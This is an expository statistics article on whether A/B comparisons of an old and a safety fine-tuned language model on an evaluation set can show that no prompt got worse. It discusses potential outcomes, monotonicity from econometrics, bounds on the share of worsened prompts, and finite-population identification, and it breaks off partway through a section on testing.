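# Can A/B comparisons on a fixed evaluation set show that a safety fine-tune never makes any prompt worse?

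## What does it mean to say that no prompt got worse?

A safety fine-tune is further training of an existing language model, meant to make its answers safer. Developers use it to stop a model from helping with phishing or weapons, for instance, but it can also change other behaviour. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Developers usually run an A/B comparison before releasing the new model. The old and new models answer prompts from a list, called the evaluation set, and a grader marks each answer. An answer that passes the grading rule scores 1, and one that fails scores 0. Both giving harmful help and refusing a harmless request may count as failures.

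Suppose the list has 1,000 prompts, and acceptable answers rise from 80% under the old model to 90% under the new one. The developer would now like to add a stronger sentence to the release notes: no prompt got worse. The percentages do not support it. They mean that 800 prompts passed before and 900 pass now, a net gain of 100, and quite different changes add up to that. The fine-tune may have repaired 100 prompts and left the other 900 as they were. It may also have repaired 200 and broken 100. Anyone who sends one of those 100 broken prompts gets a bad answer where the old model gave a good one, and the headline figure is 90% in both cases. (Collecting more data on the two averages does not help, for reasons that the next section works out.)

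### Two results for every prompt

Whether a prompt got worse depends on two results, the one it would get from the old model and the one it would get from the new model. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on one unit as the difference between the unit's two potential outcomes, and stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Here the unit is a prompt, the treatment is the new model and the alternative is the old one. The effect on a prompt is +1, 0 or −1, and the average over the 1,000 prompts is +0.10. Holland also warns that if effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit of interest, however carefully it is estimated.

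Each prompt has two results, and each result has two possible values, so there are four types of prompt. The ten prompts below are invented examples, chosen to include all four types.

| | Prompt | Old model | New model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain how vaccines work | 1 | 1 | always acceptable |
| 2 | Write a phishing e-mail from a bank | 0 | 1 | improved |
| 3 | Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix? | 1 | 0 | worsened |
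| 4 | Summarise a court ruling | 1 | 1 | always acceptable |
| 5 | Help me get into my neighbour's e-mail account | 0 | 1 | improved |
| 6 | A request for malware, wrapped in a short story | 0 | 0 | never acceptable |
| 7 | Translate a recipe | 1 | 1 | always acceptable |
| 8 | Draft a threat to a witness | 1 | 1 | always acceptable |
| 9 | What is the highest safe dose of a common painkiller? | 0 | 0 | never acceptable |
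| 10 | Explain a tax form | 1 | 1 | always acceptable |

The old model passes six of these prompts and the new one passes seven. This is the same ten-point gain as in the larger example, and it comes from two prompts that improved and one that got worse. The one that got worse, prompt 3, shows a typical failure. The new model refuses a question about avoiding poisonous fumes as if it were a request to make them. Prompt 8 scores 1 for both models because both correctly refuse it.

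Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, give a formula in which the share harmed equals the share who benefit minus the average effect. In the table, that is 0.1 = 0.2 − 0.1. They call it a "prevailing myth" that the average effect is the proportion of people who benefit. The two are equal only when nobody is harmed. So a developer who reads "up ten points" as "one prompt in ten improved and the rest did not change" has already assumed that no prompt got worse.

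Much of the relevant theory comes from economics, where the four types have other names. The names come from studies in which a researcher offers something, such as a place in a training scheme, to people chosen at random and records who takes it up. Compliers take it up only if they get the offer, and defiers only if they don't. Always-takers take it up whether or not they get the offer, and never-takers don't take it up in either case. In an A/B comparison, going to the new model corresponds to getting the offer, and receiving an acceptable answer corresponds to taking it up, so improved prompts are compliers and worsened prompts are defiers. *Counting Defiers*, a paper on estimating the number of each type, credits the vocabulary to Balke and Pearl (1993) and to Angrist and colleagues (1996).

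### No harm, and no mixture of harm and benefit

The no-harm claim is that the set contains no worsened prompts. The literature uses "monotonicity" both for this claim and for a weaker condition. Mueller and Pearl use it to mean that the probability of harm is zero, which is the no-harm claim. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) uses it to mean that all effects point the same way, so the set does not contain both worsened and improved prompts. "Same-sign condition" is a safer name for this weaker condition. If W is the number of worsened prompts and I the number of improved ones, the no-harm claim is W = 0, and the same-sign condition is min(W, I) = 0, meaning that at least one of the two counts is zero.

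A bad fine-tune shows how the same-sign condition differs from the no-harm claim. If the new model breaks 50 prompts and repairs none, every effect is zero or negative, so the same-sign condition holds even though the no-harm claim is false. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote and point out that the hypothesis of no defiers can generally be tested, because it implies that the average effect cannot be negative. If acceptable answers on the whole list fell from 80% to 75%, that would be enough to refute the no-harm claim, but the same-sign condition could still hold.

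For a fine-tune that raised the score, the same-sign condition is equivalent to no prompt getting worse. In the running example, I − W = 100, so some prompts improved. If the set cannot contain both improved and worsened prompts, W must be zero. The same holds when the average effect is exactly zero, because then I = W, and if either is zero, both are. This is why theorems about the same-sign condition are relevant to safety fine-tunes.

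The shortcut requires that the score rose on the whole set, and a developer who ran each model on only half of the prompts can only estimate whether it did. With 500 prompts per model and pass rates of 80% and 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the ten-point gain is more than four standard errors above zero. If the gain were one point, the developer couldn't tell whether the average had risen or fallen, and so couldn't tell whether the two conditions were equivalent.

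### Which prompts, and which run

"No prompt" can mean no prompt on the list or no prompt that anyone might send. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate statistical problems. In what they call the superpopulation view, the units studied are random draws from an unlimited source, and the claim is about that source. Patients in a drug trial fit this view, because doctors want to know about the many later patients with the same condition. In the finite-population, or design-based, view, the units and their potential outcomes are fixed, and the only randomness is in which unit gets which treatment. The 50 US states fit this view, since it is odd to imagine them as a sample from infinitely many states.

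An evaluation set is like the patients if its prompts were drawn at random from last month's logs. It is like the states if testers wrote the prompts by hand, or if it collects past failures that the developer has promised not to repeat. A claim about a fixed evaluation set is the more modest of the two because it covers only the prompts on a given list, so it can be true even if a prompt outside the list gets worse.

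"Got worse" is also ambiguous because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass on a prompt in one run and fail on it in the next. The claim that no prompt got worse can be about the observed runs or about the underlying probability of failure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when developers replace a model with its successor, uses observed answers and configures the models so that those answers are reproducible. In this setting, a negative flip is a prompt that the old model answers correctly and the new one incorrectly, and the negative flip rate is the share of such prompts among those the old model got right. In the table of ten, the rate is one in six. If the fine-tune in the larger example broke 100 prompts, it is 100 in 800, or 12.5%. Random answers need separate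 treatment, and until then it is simplest to assume that each model has one fixed answer to each prompt.

### One model per prompt, or both

A developer can collect the results in two ways. In a split comparison, the developer randomly assigns each prompt to only one of the two models, say 500 to the old and 500 to the new. In a paired comparison, both models answer every prompt.

A split comparison leaves one blank in every row of the table. If prompt 3 goes to the new model, the developer sees a 0, just as for prompt 6, which never got an acceptable response. If it goes to the old model, the developer sees a 1, just as for prompt 1. In both cases, the developer can't tell that prompt 3 got worse. One cannot observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." Imbens and Angrist (1994), whose work introduced the monotonicity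 condition into economics, start from the same fact and conclude that researchers have to compare different people.

It is easier to compare two models on the same prompt than two treatments on the same person. Holland's example of a hard case is a fourth grader who spends a year on one arithmetic programme and so can never spend that year on another. His example of an easy case is a light switch, which one can try both ways. Trying both ways works under two assumptions. The result under the first treatment must not depend on when one applies it (temporal stability), and applying it must not alter the later result under the second treatment (causal transience). A text prompt sent to two stored models is close to the light switch case, because the prompt is the same string after the old model has answered it and the developer can keep both models unchanged. Holland's caveat also applies, since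 he would trust the switch less if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason, and the answers of a model with random outputs vary from one run to the next.

Developers split live prompts between the two models because the result that matters is sometimes a person's reaction. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that a chat application can generate a second answer to a user's query and log it, at double the cost. But the user never sees that answer, so they can't react to it. A developer can still replay live prompts through both models and pair the answers if the grading rule depends only on the text, but has to split the prompts if "acceptable" means that the user copied the draft or came back the next day.

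Live traffic also doesn't keep the set of prompts fixed, because users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail assistant. The old and new models both give usable answers to 90% of routine requests, and the new model raises the rate on difficult requests from 30% to 70%. Yet in a two-turn live test the new model scores about 81% to the old model's 87%, because its better first drafts encourage users to come back with harder requests. Such a test compares each model on the prompts it attracts, so a model can lose without doing worse on any kind of prompt.

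Testing refusals live also raises an ethical problem. *RAW* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the effects of refusals from existing logs, points out that a live test of a refusal policy requires the operator to deliberately comply with risky prompts that the policy would otherwise refuse. Those are the prompts at issue in a safety fine-tune.

In studies with human participants, as with Holland's fourth grader, the same person cannot be observed from the same starting point under both conditions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with language models and the internet, others with the internet alone. By the end, participants were no longer novices, so they could not repeat the study in the other group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks instead of people.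 It had 57 software developers submit more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. But a developer who has fixed a bug cannot fix it afresh under the other condition. The study also had a selection problem, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

Some environments do not return to their starting state after a trial. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratories. Physical trials of these programs need engineered resets, and some experiments cannot be reset at all. For example, if the old model's program uses up a sample, the new model's program cannot run on that same sample.

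Cost is a weaker reason not to pair. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at June 2026 prices, one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models. One model cost $2,270 on a related benchmark with longer runs. Pairing requires a full pass with each model, while splitting the tasks divides one pass between them. The extra cost will not stop a large company from pairing, but it starts to matter when every task needs dozens of repeat runs or when an outside auditor is paying.

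### When one prompt's result depends on the others

The table of potential outcomes has exactly two results per prompt, which makes sense only if a prompt's result under a given model does not depend on which model the other prompts are sent to. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. It holds for ordinary evaluation prompts, because each one starts a new conversation and the model keeps nothing from the previous one.

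An agent's memory can change how often it succeeds at the same task. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents do a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then a similar task with the same service. In some runs they changed a detail of the service between the two tasks without telling the agent, such as which end of a priority scale was highest. When the documentation didn't explain what such a value meant, agents with no earlier task succeeded at the final task 63% of the time. On the same final task, agents always succeeded if their earlier task matched the current service, but only 23% of the time if it predated the change. Out-of-date experience also lowered success when the agent carried it over in a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script.

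The damage can occur even when the service stays the same. *LifeMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports that changing only the order of tasks lowered the score of an agent running GPT-4o-mini from 44.13, with similar tasks grouped together, to 39.63, with tasks in random order.

When a split comparison of such an agent includes two calendar bookings, the new model's agent handles the second with a memory of the first only if it also received the first. The second booking may therefore have as many results under the new model as there are ways to divide the other prompts between the two models, so "worsened" has no single meaning for it. Pairing alone does not fix this, because each agent's results still depend on the order in which it received the tasks.

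The usual remedy is to wipe the environment and set it up again before every trial, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) prescribes. That restores the two-column table, but the developer then tests an agent without memories, while users may get one that has them. Where memory is part of the product, it may be better to treat a whole sequence of tasks as one long prompt and grade the sequence. Wiping the environment also does not erase what users remember. Li assumes that conversations with different users are independent, and concedes that this fails if users learn from each other.

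When the developer has a list of plain text prompts and controls both models, none of these obstacles prevents pairing, and every row then has a result from each model. The developer can count the prompts that passed under the old model and failed under the new one. But a count of zero may be luck if the answers are random, the grader may have marked a bad answer as good, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs will probably not appear in a single run. The limits of paired comparisons therefore depend on how many runs the developer makes and how good the grading is. Split comparisons have harsher limits because half of every row is missing, and these limits apply wherever the evidence comes from live users, human participants or environments that nobody can reset.

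## Why can group averages not rule out worsened prompts?

The two pass rates in a split comparison come from different prompts, so they don't show how the two results are related within each prompt. Economists had the same problem in the early 1990s when they tried to measure the effects of things people choose for themselves. They dealt with it by making an assumption, and a developer who says that no prompt got worse is making nearly the same one.

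### The assumption economists made

Suppose a researcher wants to know how military service affects earnings. Comparing veterans with other men is misleading, because men who volunteer may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their pay. The researcher can instead use the Vietnam-era draft, in which the United States randomly assigned lottery numbers to dates of birth and drafted men with low numbers first. A low number made a man more likely to serve and presumably affected his earnings in no other way. Economists call such a variable an instrument. To estimate the effect of service, they divide the difference in average earnings between men with low and high numbers by the difference in the share who served.

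Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out whose effect this ratio measures. The lottery number doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers serve, so neither group contributes to the ratio. That leaves the compliers, who serve only if their number is low, and any defiers, who serve only if it is high. Because the lottery number changes service in opposite directions for these two groups, their effects can cancel out.

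Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people attend a training scheme only if they are offered a place (compliers), and 20% attend only if they aren't (defiers). Attending raises compliers' earnings by $2,000 and defiers' earnings by $4,000. Offering everyone a place then raises average earnings by $600 through the compliers and lowers them by $800 through the defiers, for a net fall of $200. Attendance rises by ten percentage points, so the ratio of the change in earnings to the change in attendance is −$2,000, even though the scheme helps everyone who attends.

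Imbens and Angrist discuss three assumptions that prevent this. The first is that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. The second is that nobody takes the treatment under one value of the instrument, as when people without an offer cannot get in. The third, which they proposed, is monotonicity, which here means the same-sign condition applied to people's choices. If it holds and the offer raises attendance, there are no defiers, and the ratio equals the average effect among compliers. They named this the local average treatment effect. In the draft example, it is the average effect on men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one.

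Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1996, showed what the ratio becomes when the assumption fails:

estimate = (1 + λ) × effect on compliers − λ × effect on defiers,

where λ is the share of defiers divided by the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. In the training example, λ is 0.2 / (0.3 − 0.2) = 2, and the formula gives 3 × $2,000 − 2 × $4,000 = −$2,000, as before. Edwards, Fiorini and colleagues (2013), in *Is Monotonicity in an IV and RD Design Testable?*, point out that λ has no upper limit, so the estimate need not even lie between the two groups' effects. de Chaisemartin (2017) likewise warns that this weighted difference can be a very misleading measure. (If the two groups have the same average effect, defiers do no damage, but a researcher rarely knows that.)

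So a lot depended on an assumption that nobody could check, because it concerns what the same man would do with a low number and with a high number, and he only ever makes one of those choices. Imbens and Angrist call the condition "fundamentally untestable" and say that researchers have to argue for it case by case. They find it plausible for the draft, where a defier would be a man who serves if his number is high but avoids service if it is low. They also find it plausible for a drug trial in which patients decide whether to follow their assignment, since someone who would get the drug without being offered it would presumably accept an offer.

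Imbens and Angrist reject monotonicity in a third case, which is the closest to a comparison of two language models. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and official B admits more people than official A. Monotonicity then requires B to admit every applicant A would have admitted. Imbens and Angrist think this unlikely if admission rests on several criteria, because B may be more lenient overall but stricter on one of them. Similarly, a safety fine-tuned model may pass more prompts overall because it has become better at avoiding harmful help, even if it has become worse at avoiding needless refusals.

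Research on school starting ages provides an example of such an argument. Several economists used date of birth as an instrument for the age at which children start school. Edwards and colleagues recount an objection by Barua and Lang (2009), who looked at American states where children had to reach a certain age by September. Nearly all children born in the first quarter of the year started in the September after their fifth birthday. Some born in the last quarter started before they turned five, and others waited a year and started older than the first-quarter children. Being born late in the year therefore seems to lower the starting age for some children and raise it for others. This argument relies on knowledge of how parents behave, and a developer could argue the same way from knowledge of what the fine-tune taught.

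The economists needed monotonicity to estimate something else, such as the effect of service on earnings, and their estimate might still be tolerable if there were a few defiers. In an A/B comparison, the absence of defiers is the whole claim, so a developer who assumes monotonicity is assuming the conclusion.

### Two mixes of prompts that give the same data

Statisticians say a quantity is not identified if at least two of its values give the same probability distribution of the data, so that no sample, however large, can tell those values apart. A short algebraic proof shows that the share of worsened prompts is not identified in the superpopulation view, where the prompts are random draws from an unlimited source.

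Let W and I now stand for the shares of worsened and improved prompts in the source, rather than for counts. Let P be the share that pass under both models and F the share that fail under both. The four shares add up to 1. The old model passes the prompts in P and W, and the new model passes those in P and I, so the old rate a and the new rate b are

a = P + W and b = P + I.

Suppose the developer sends 500 random prompts to the new model and another 500 to the old model. Each prompt passes independently, with probability b on the new model and a on the old one. The chance of any particular set of results therefore depends on the four shares only through a and b.

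Any mix that contains worsened prompts, and at least as many improved ones, has the same old and new pass rates as some mix with no worsened prompts. To construct that second mix, we subtract the worsened share W from both the worsened and improved shares, then add W to both the share that always passes and the share that always fails. The resulting shares are P + W always passing, I − W improved, 0 worsened and F + W always failing, which still add up to 1. The old rate is still (P + W) + 0 = a, and the new rate is still (P + W) + (I − W) = b.

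In the running example, this turns a fine-tune that broke one prompt in ten into one that broke none:

| | Always acceptable | Improved | Worsened | Never acceptable | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With worsened prompts | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Without worsened prompts | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

We can do the same thing by hand in the earlier table of ten prompts by swapping the new model's results for prompt 2, the phishing e-mail, and prompt 3, the question about household cleaners. The phishing prompt then fails under both models and the cleaning question passes under both, so no prompt gets worse, but the column totals are still six and seven.

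Christy and Kowalski (2025), in *Counting Defiers in Health Care*, put the same argument in terms of likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a given mix. For every mix that violates monotonicity, there is one that satisfies it and has exactly the same likelihood. This limits any test of the no-harm claim. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every mix where the claim is true, it also raises a true alarm at most 5% of the time under the first mix in the table above, because that mix produces data with the same distribution as the second. The test therefore has no more power to detect harm in the first mix than rejecting the claim at random 5% of the time.

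If the worsened share is larger than the improved share, moving an amount equal to the improved share leaves a mix with some worsened prompts and no improved ones. This mix still satisfies the same-sign condition, so that condition is always compatible with the data, as Chen and colleagues also show.

Their most extreme example has two sources of units, each with a 50% success rate under either treatment. If the units are prompts, half of those in the first source pass with both models and half fail with both, so the fine-tune changed nothing. In the second source, half of the prompts got worse and half improved, so the fine-tune reversed every result. If the developer draws two prompts from one source and sends one to each model, both may pass, both may fail, or only one of the two models may pass its prompt. Counting which model passes, there are four possible results, and each has probability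 one quarter in both sources.

The proof relies on random draws from a source. On a fixed list, swapping results as above still preserves both averages, but this does not show that it preserves the whole distribution of the data.

### How many prompts could have got worse?

The pass rates do put limits on the worsened share. A worsened prompt is one that the old model passes, so there cannot be more of them than a. It is also one that the new model fails, so there cannot be more of them than 1 − b. From below, subtracting the two equations for a and b gives W = I + (a − b), and since I cannot be negative, W is at least a − b. It also cannot be less than zero. Together,

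max(0, a − b) ≤ W ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

These limits are the tightest possible without further information. For any W within them, the shares W, P = a − W, I = b − a + W and F = 1 − b − W are all zero or more, add up to 1, and reproduce both pass rates.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the worsened share lies between 0 and 10%, and the improved share, which is always ten points larger, between 10% and 20%. The two fine-tunes imagined at the outset, one that broke nothing and one that broke 100 of the 1,000 prompts, are therefore the two extremes. Other pass rates give quite different ranges:

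| Old rate | New rate | Worsened share | Improved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 50% | 0 to 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 0 to 40% | 10 to 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 0 to 10% | 10 to 20% |
| 95% | 99% | 0 to 1% | 4 to 5% |
| 80% | 75% | 5 to 25% | 0 to 20% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Gains of the same size can allow very different numbers of worsened prompts. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both ten points, but the first allows four times as many worsened prompts. The worsened share must be small in the second case because the new model fails on only 10% of prompts.

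These limits follow from a general rule about two events that is much older than the study of treatment effects. If one event has probability u and the other has probability v, the probability that both happen is at least u + v − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of u and v. Here, the first event is the old model passing, with probability a, and the second is the new model failing, with probability 1 − b. Christy and Kowalski trace the result to Boole (1854), Hoeffding (1940) and Fréchet (1957), and statisticians usually call the limits the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds.

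Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, applied the classical inequalities to social programmes, where a government may want to know how many participants were made worse off as well as the average gain. They found that responses to programmes varied a good deal, and that the inequalities were "not very informative" about how. They therefore added assumptions about how people decide whether to take part and about how strongly a person's outcomes with and without the programme are related.

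An assumption of that second kind seems reasonable for language models, since a prompt that the old model handles well is probably easier than average for the new one too. If passing under the old model does not make failure under the new one more likely, the worsened share can be no larger than a × (1 − b), which is what it would be if the two results were unrelated. In the running example, that lowers the upper limit from 10% to 8%. With pass rates of 50% and 60%, it halves the limit from 40% to 20%. The lower limit is still zero in both cases. The developer has a better idea of how bad things could be, but is no closer to showing that nothing got worse.

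More data would not narrow the range either. With 500 prompts per model, the estimated upper limit of 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. With 50,000, the standard error would fall to about 0.13 points, but the worsened share could still be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Fan and Park (2006) explain in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* that randomisation reveals how outcomes are distributed in each group, but two independent samples carry no information on how the two potential outcomes depend on each other.

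### A fall refutes the claim, but a rise does not confirm it

A fall in the pass rate refutes the no-harm claim, and the size of the fall is a lower limit on the share of prompts that got worse. If the rate fell from 80% to 75%, at least 5% of prompts got worse. In a split comparison, though, chance alone could produce a fall. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. A five-point fall is 1.9 times that, which is enough to reject the no-harm claim in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

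If the pass rate rises or stays the same, the lower limit on worsened prompts is zero and the upper limit is usually well above zero. A fall in the pass rate would have disproved the claim that no prompt got worse, but a fine-tune that breaks many prompts avoids a fall as long as it repairs at least as many. The test is especially weak for safety fine-tuning, because developers fine-tune a model expecting it to improve on dangerous requests, and those improvements can easily outweigh new refusals of harmless ones.

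A rise confirms the claim only when the upper limit is also zero, which happens if the new model never fails or the old model never succeeded. Mueller and Pearl derive these two conditions for data from a randomised trial and note that they rarely hold because they are equalities. Their example of the second is advertising for a new product. People who have never heard of it cannot buy it, so no advertisement can lose a sale.

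Neither condition helps a developer much. A perfect score for the new model would rule out worsened prompts if it held for the whole source, but a perfect score on 500 sampled prompts doesn't establish that. A model that fails on one prompt in 200 still has about an 8% chance of passing all 500. The other condition, that the old model fails every prompt, is easy to arrange by building the evaluation set from attacks that succeeded against the old model. None of those prompts can get worse, so the no-harm claim is true before anyone trains the new model, and it doesn't cover harmless requests that the new model might refuse.

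With more assumptions or data, more possible results can contradict the claim that no prompt gets worse. For example, Kitagawa (2015) tests monotonicity jointly with the other assumptions behind an instrumental variable.

### Scores with more than two levels

Many evaluations grade answers on a scale, say from 0 to 100, instead of marking them as pass or fail. The extra detail makes it harder to confirm that nothing got worse, although it also makes harm easier to detect.

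Fan and Park study outcomes on a continuous scale, using bounds on the difference between two random quantities that go back to Makarov's (1981) answer to a question posed by Kolmogorov. Here, the bounds limit the share of prompts whose score fell. They depend on how fine-tuning changes the share of answers at or below each possible score. The largest increase in that share, at any score, is the smallest possible share of worsened prompts. The largest decrease, subtracted from 1, is the largest possible share of worsened prompts.

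The lower limit on the share of prompts that got worse can be above zero even when the mean score rises. Suppose the mean rises after the fine-tune, but the share of answers scoring 20 or less goes from 2% to 5%. Then at least 3% of prompts got worse.

The average score can stay the same even if almost every prompt gets worse. Suppose that 1,000 prompts all have different scores under the old model, and that the new model produces the same 1,000 scores. Every prompt may have kept its score, or the lowest-scoring prompt may have risen to the top score while every other prompt dropped to the next lower one. In the second case, 999 prompts got slightly worse and one got much better. Under pass-or-fail grading, at most 50% of prompts can get worse if the pass rate stays the same.

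Economists have disagreed about how to read such comparisons. Angrist and Imbens (1995) studied how quarter of birth affects years of schooling. They reasoned that if being born later in the year never reduces anyone's schooling, the share of people who reach any given level of schooling should be at least as high among those born later. Their data showed this pattern at every level, which they called "important evidence in favor of the monotonicity assumption". Edwards and colleagues reply that monotonicity may fail even when the pattern is perfect, and the example of the 1,000 scores supports them.

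They also argue that a break in the pattern does not refute monotonicity if the researcher sees each person under only one condition. This claim seems too strong for a randomised comparison with many prompts, because the distribution of scores in each group closely matches what that model would have produced on all the prompts. Chen and colleagues likewise list outcomes with more than two levels among the cases where monotonicity has testable implications. If the share of very low scores rises by more than chance can explain, a developer should conclude that some prompts got worse.

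## Does treating the evaluation set as fixed make the claim testable?

The proof that a split comparison cannot distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one relied on random draws from an unlimited source, but a developer with a fixed evaluation set makes no such draws. Chen and colleagues show that this changes the formal answer, because on a fixed list two different mixes of prompt types always give different distributions of data, even if both pass rates are the same. They also show that a developer can do very little with the difference.

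### Only the split is random

In the finite-population view, the only random element is which prompts go to which model. There are about 10^299 ways to send 500 of 1,000 prompts to the new model and the rest to the old one. All are equally likely, and the developer sees the results of only one.

This way of thinking dates back to 1923, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote about field trials in which each plot has a potential yield for every variety of a crop, although a farmer can sow only one. R. A. Fisher's best-known example, from 1935, is a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He proposed giving her four cups of each kind in random order and asking her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. This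 calculation depends only on the random order, which the experimenter controls, so the cups don't have to be a sample of anything.

Treating the evaluation set as fixed suits many evaluations of language models. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) says that when two models are compared on the same problems, the benchmark itself is the target, because anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same problems. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) also treat benchmarking as finite-population inference, estimating a model's accuracy on a whole list of questions from its answers to some of them. By choosing the questions well, they match the precision of random selection with as few as a fifth as many questions. However, accuracy is an average, so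 it doesn't determine how many prompts got worse.

### A list of two prompts

Chen and colleagues begin with the smallest possible case, a list of two prompts, where a coin toss decides which goes to the new model and which to the old. In one such list, both models respond acceptably to one prompt and neither does to the other, so the fine-tune changed nothing. In another, the fine-tune made one prompt better and the other worse.

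| Prompts on the list | Prompt sent to the new model | Passes from the new model | Passes from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable, never acceptable | Always acceptable | 1 | 0 |
| Always acceptable, never acceptable | Never acceptable | 0 | 1 |
| Improved, worsened | Improved | 1 | 1 |
| Improved, worsened | Worsened | 0 | 0 |

On either list, each model would pass exactly one of the two prompts, so the pass rates are identical. With the new model's passes written first, the unchanged list gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the reversed list gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the two lists can never produce the same result.

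Random draws hide this difference because two prompts drawn from a source can be of the same type, such as two always-acceptable prompts, which give (1, 1). That is why the unchanged and reversed sources described earlier produced all four results equally often.

### The general proof

For longer lists, let P, F, W and I be the numbers of always acceptable, never acceptable, worsened and improved prompts, which add up to n. The developer sends n₁ prompts to the new model and n₀ to the old one, then counts Y₁ passes from the new model and Y₀ from the old. Over all possible splits, the averages of these two counts are

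E[Y₁] = (n₁/n) × (P + I) and E[Y₀] = (n₀/n) × (P + W).

With the total n, that makes three equations for four unknowns. Chen and colleagues get the fourth from the product Y₁Y₀, which is the number of ways to pair a pass from the new model with a pass from the old one. There are P + I prompts that the new model would pass and P + W that the old model would pass, which makes (P + I)(P + W) pairs. But P of these pair an always acceptable prompt with itself, and that can't happen in a split, because each prompt goes to only one model. Each of the remaining pairs occurs with probability n₁n₀/(n(n − 1)). Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance, which is positive if the two counts tend to be high in the same splits and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low:

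Cov(Y₁, Y₀) = n₁n₀ / (n²(n − 1)) × [(P + I)(P + W) − nP].

The two averages and the covariance determine P, and I, W and F then follow by subtraction. Different mixes therefore give different distributions, so the four counts are identified. For the two-prompt lists, the covariance is −1/4 if nothing changed and +1/4 if everything did.

The sign depends on how prompts affect the two groups' pass counts. An always acceptable prompt adds a pass to the group it joins and none to the other, so it pushes the counts in opposite directions. But if an improved prompt in the old model's group swaps places with a worsened one in the new model's group, both counts rise.

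The formula gives these values for an even split of the 1,000 prompts in the running example:

| | Fine-tune broke no prompts | Fine-tune broke 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable prompts (P) | 800 | 700 |
| Covariance of the two counts | −20.0 | +5.0 |
| Correlation of the two counts | −0.67 | +0.17 |
| Standard deviation of the measured gain | 2.03 points | 1.45 points |

By the usual definition, the four counts are identifiable for a fixed list even without monotonicity. Chen and colleagues quote Ding and Miratrix (2019), who said instead that without monotonicity the counts "are no longer identifiable from the observed data." Chen and colleagues agree with the intuition behind that claim, which is that violations are hard to detect.

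### One split gives one pair of counts

The covariance describes how the two counts would vary together if the developer split the same prompts many times. The developer splits them only once and sees, for example, 453 passes from the new model and 396 from the old, which is a single point on a graph of one count against the other. Points from many splits would slope downwards if the fine-tune broke nothing and slightly upwards if it broke 100 prompts, but a single point has no slope. The developer also doesn't know where the centre of those points would be, because that depends on how each model would have done on the prompts it didn't receive.

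Neyman faced the same problem in 1923. His formula for the variance of an estimated gain includes the correlation between a plot's yields under two varieties, which no trial can estimate when each plot is planted with only one variety. In the table above, the measured gain would vary more from split to split if the fine-tune made no prompt worse, but a developer with only one measured gain can't tell how much it would have varied.

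The definition of identification was made for situations where more observations can always be collected. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit the term "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the problems caused by finite samples from the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". If the prompts come from a source, a developer can get more observations by collecting more prompts and sending each to one model. With a fixed list, the developer can only get more observations by splitting the same prompts between the models again. After a second split, some prompts have been through both models, which makes it a paired comparison.

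### What a test can do with one split

A single pair of counts might still be informative if some pairs are much more likely when the same-sign condition fails than when it holds. A test of the condition is a rule that specifies which pairs should lead the developer to reject it. A 5% test rejects the condition in at most 5% of splits for every list that satisfies it. The test's power against a list that violates the condition is the probability that it rejects the condition for that list. A useful test needs power above 5%, because rejecting at random 5% of the time already has 5% power.

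With two prompts, a 5% test of the same-sign condition can't reject it more than 5% of the time, whatever the result. Each possible result is certain in some case that satisfies the condition: (1, 1) if both prompts are always acceptable, (0, 0) if both are never acceptable, (1, 0) if both improved, and (0, 1) if both got worse.

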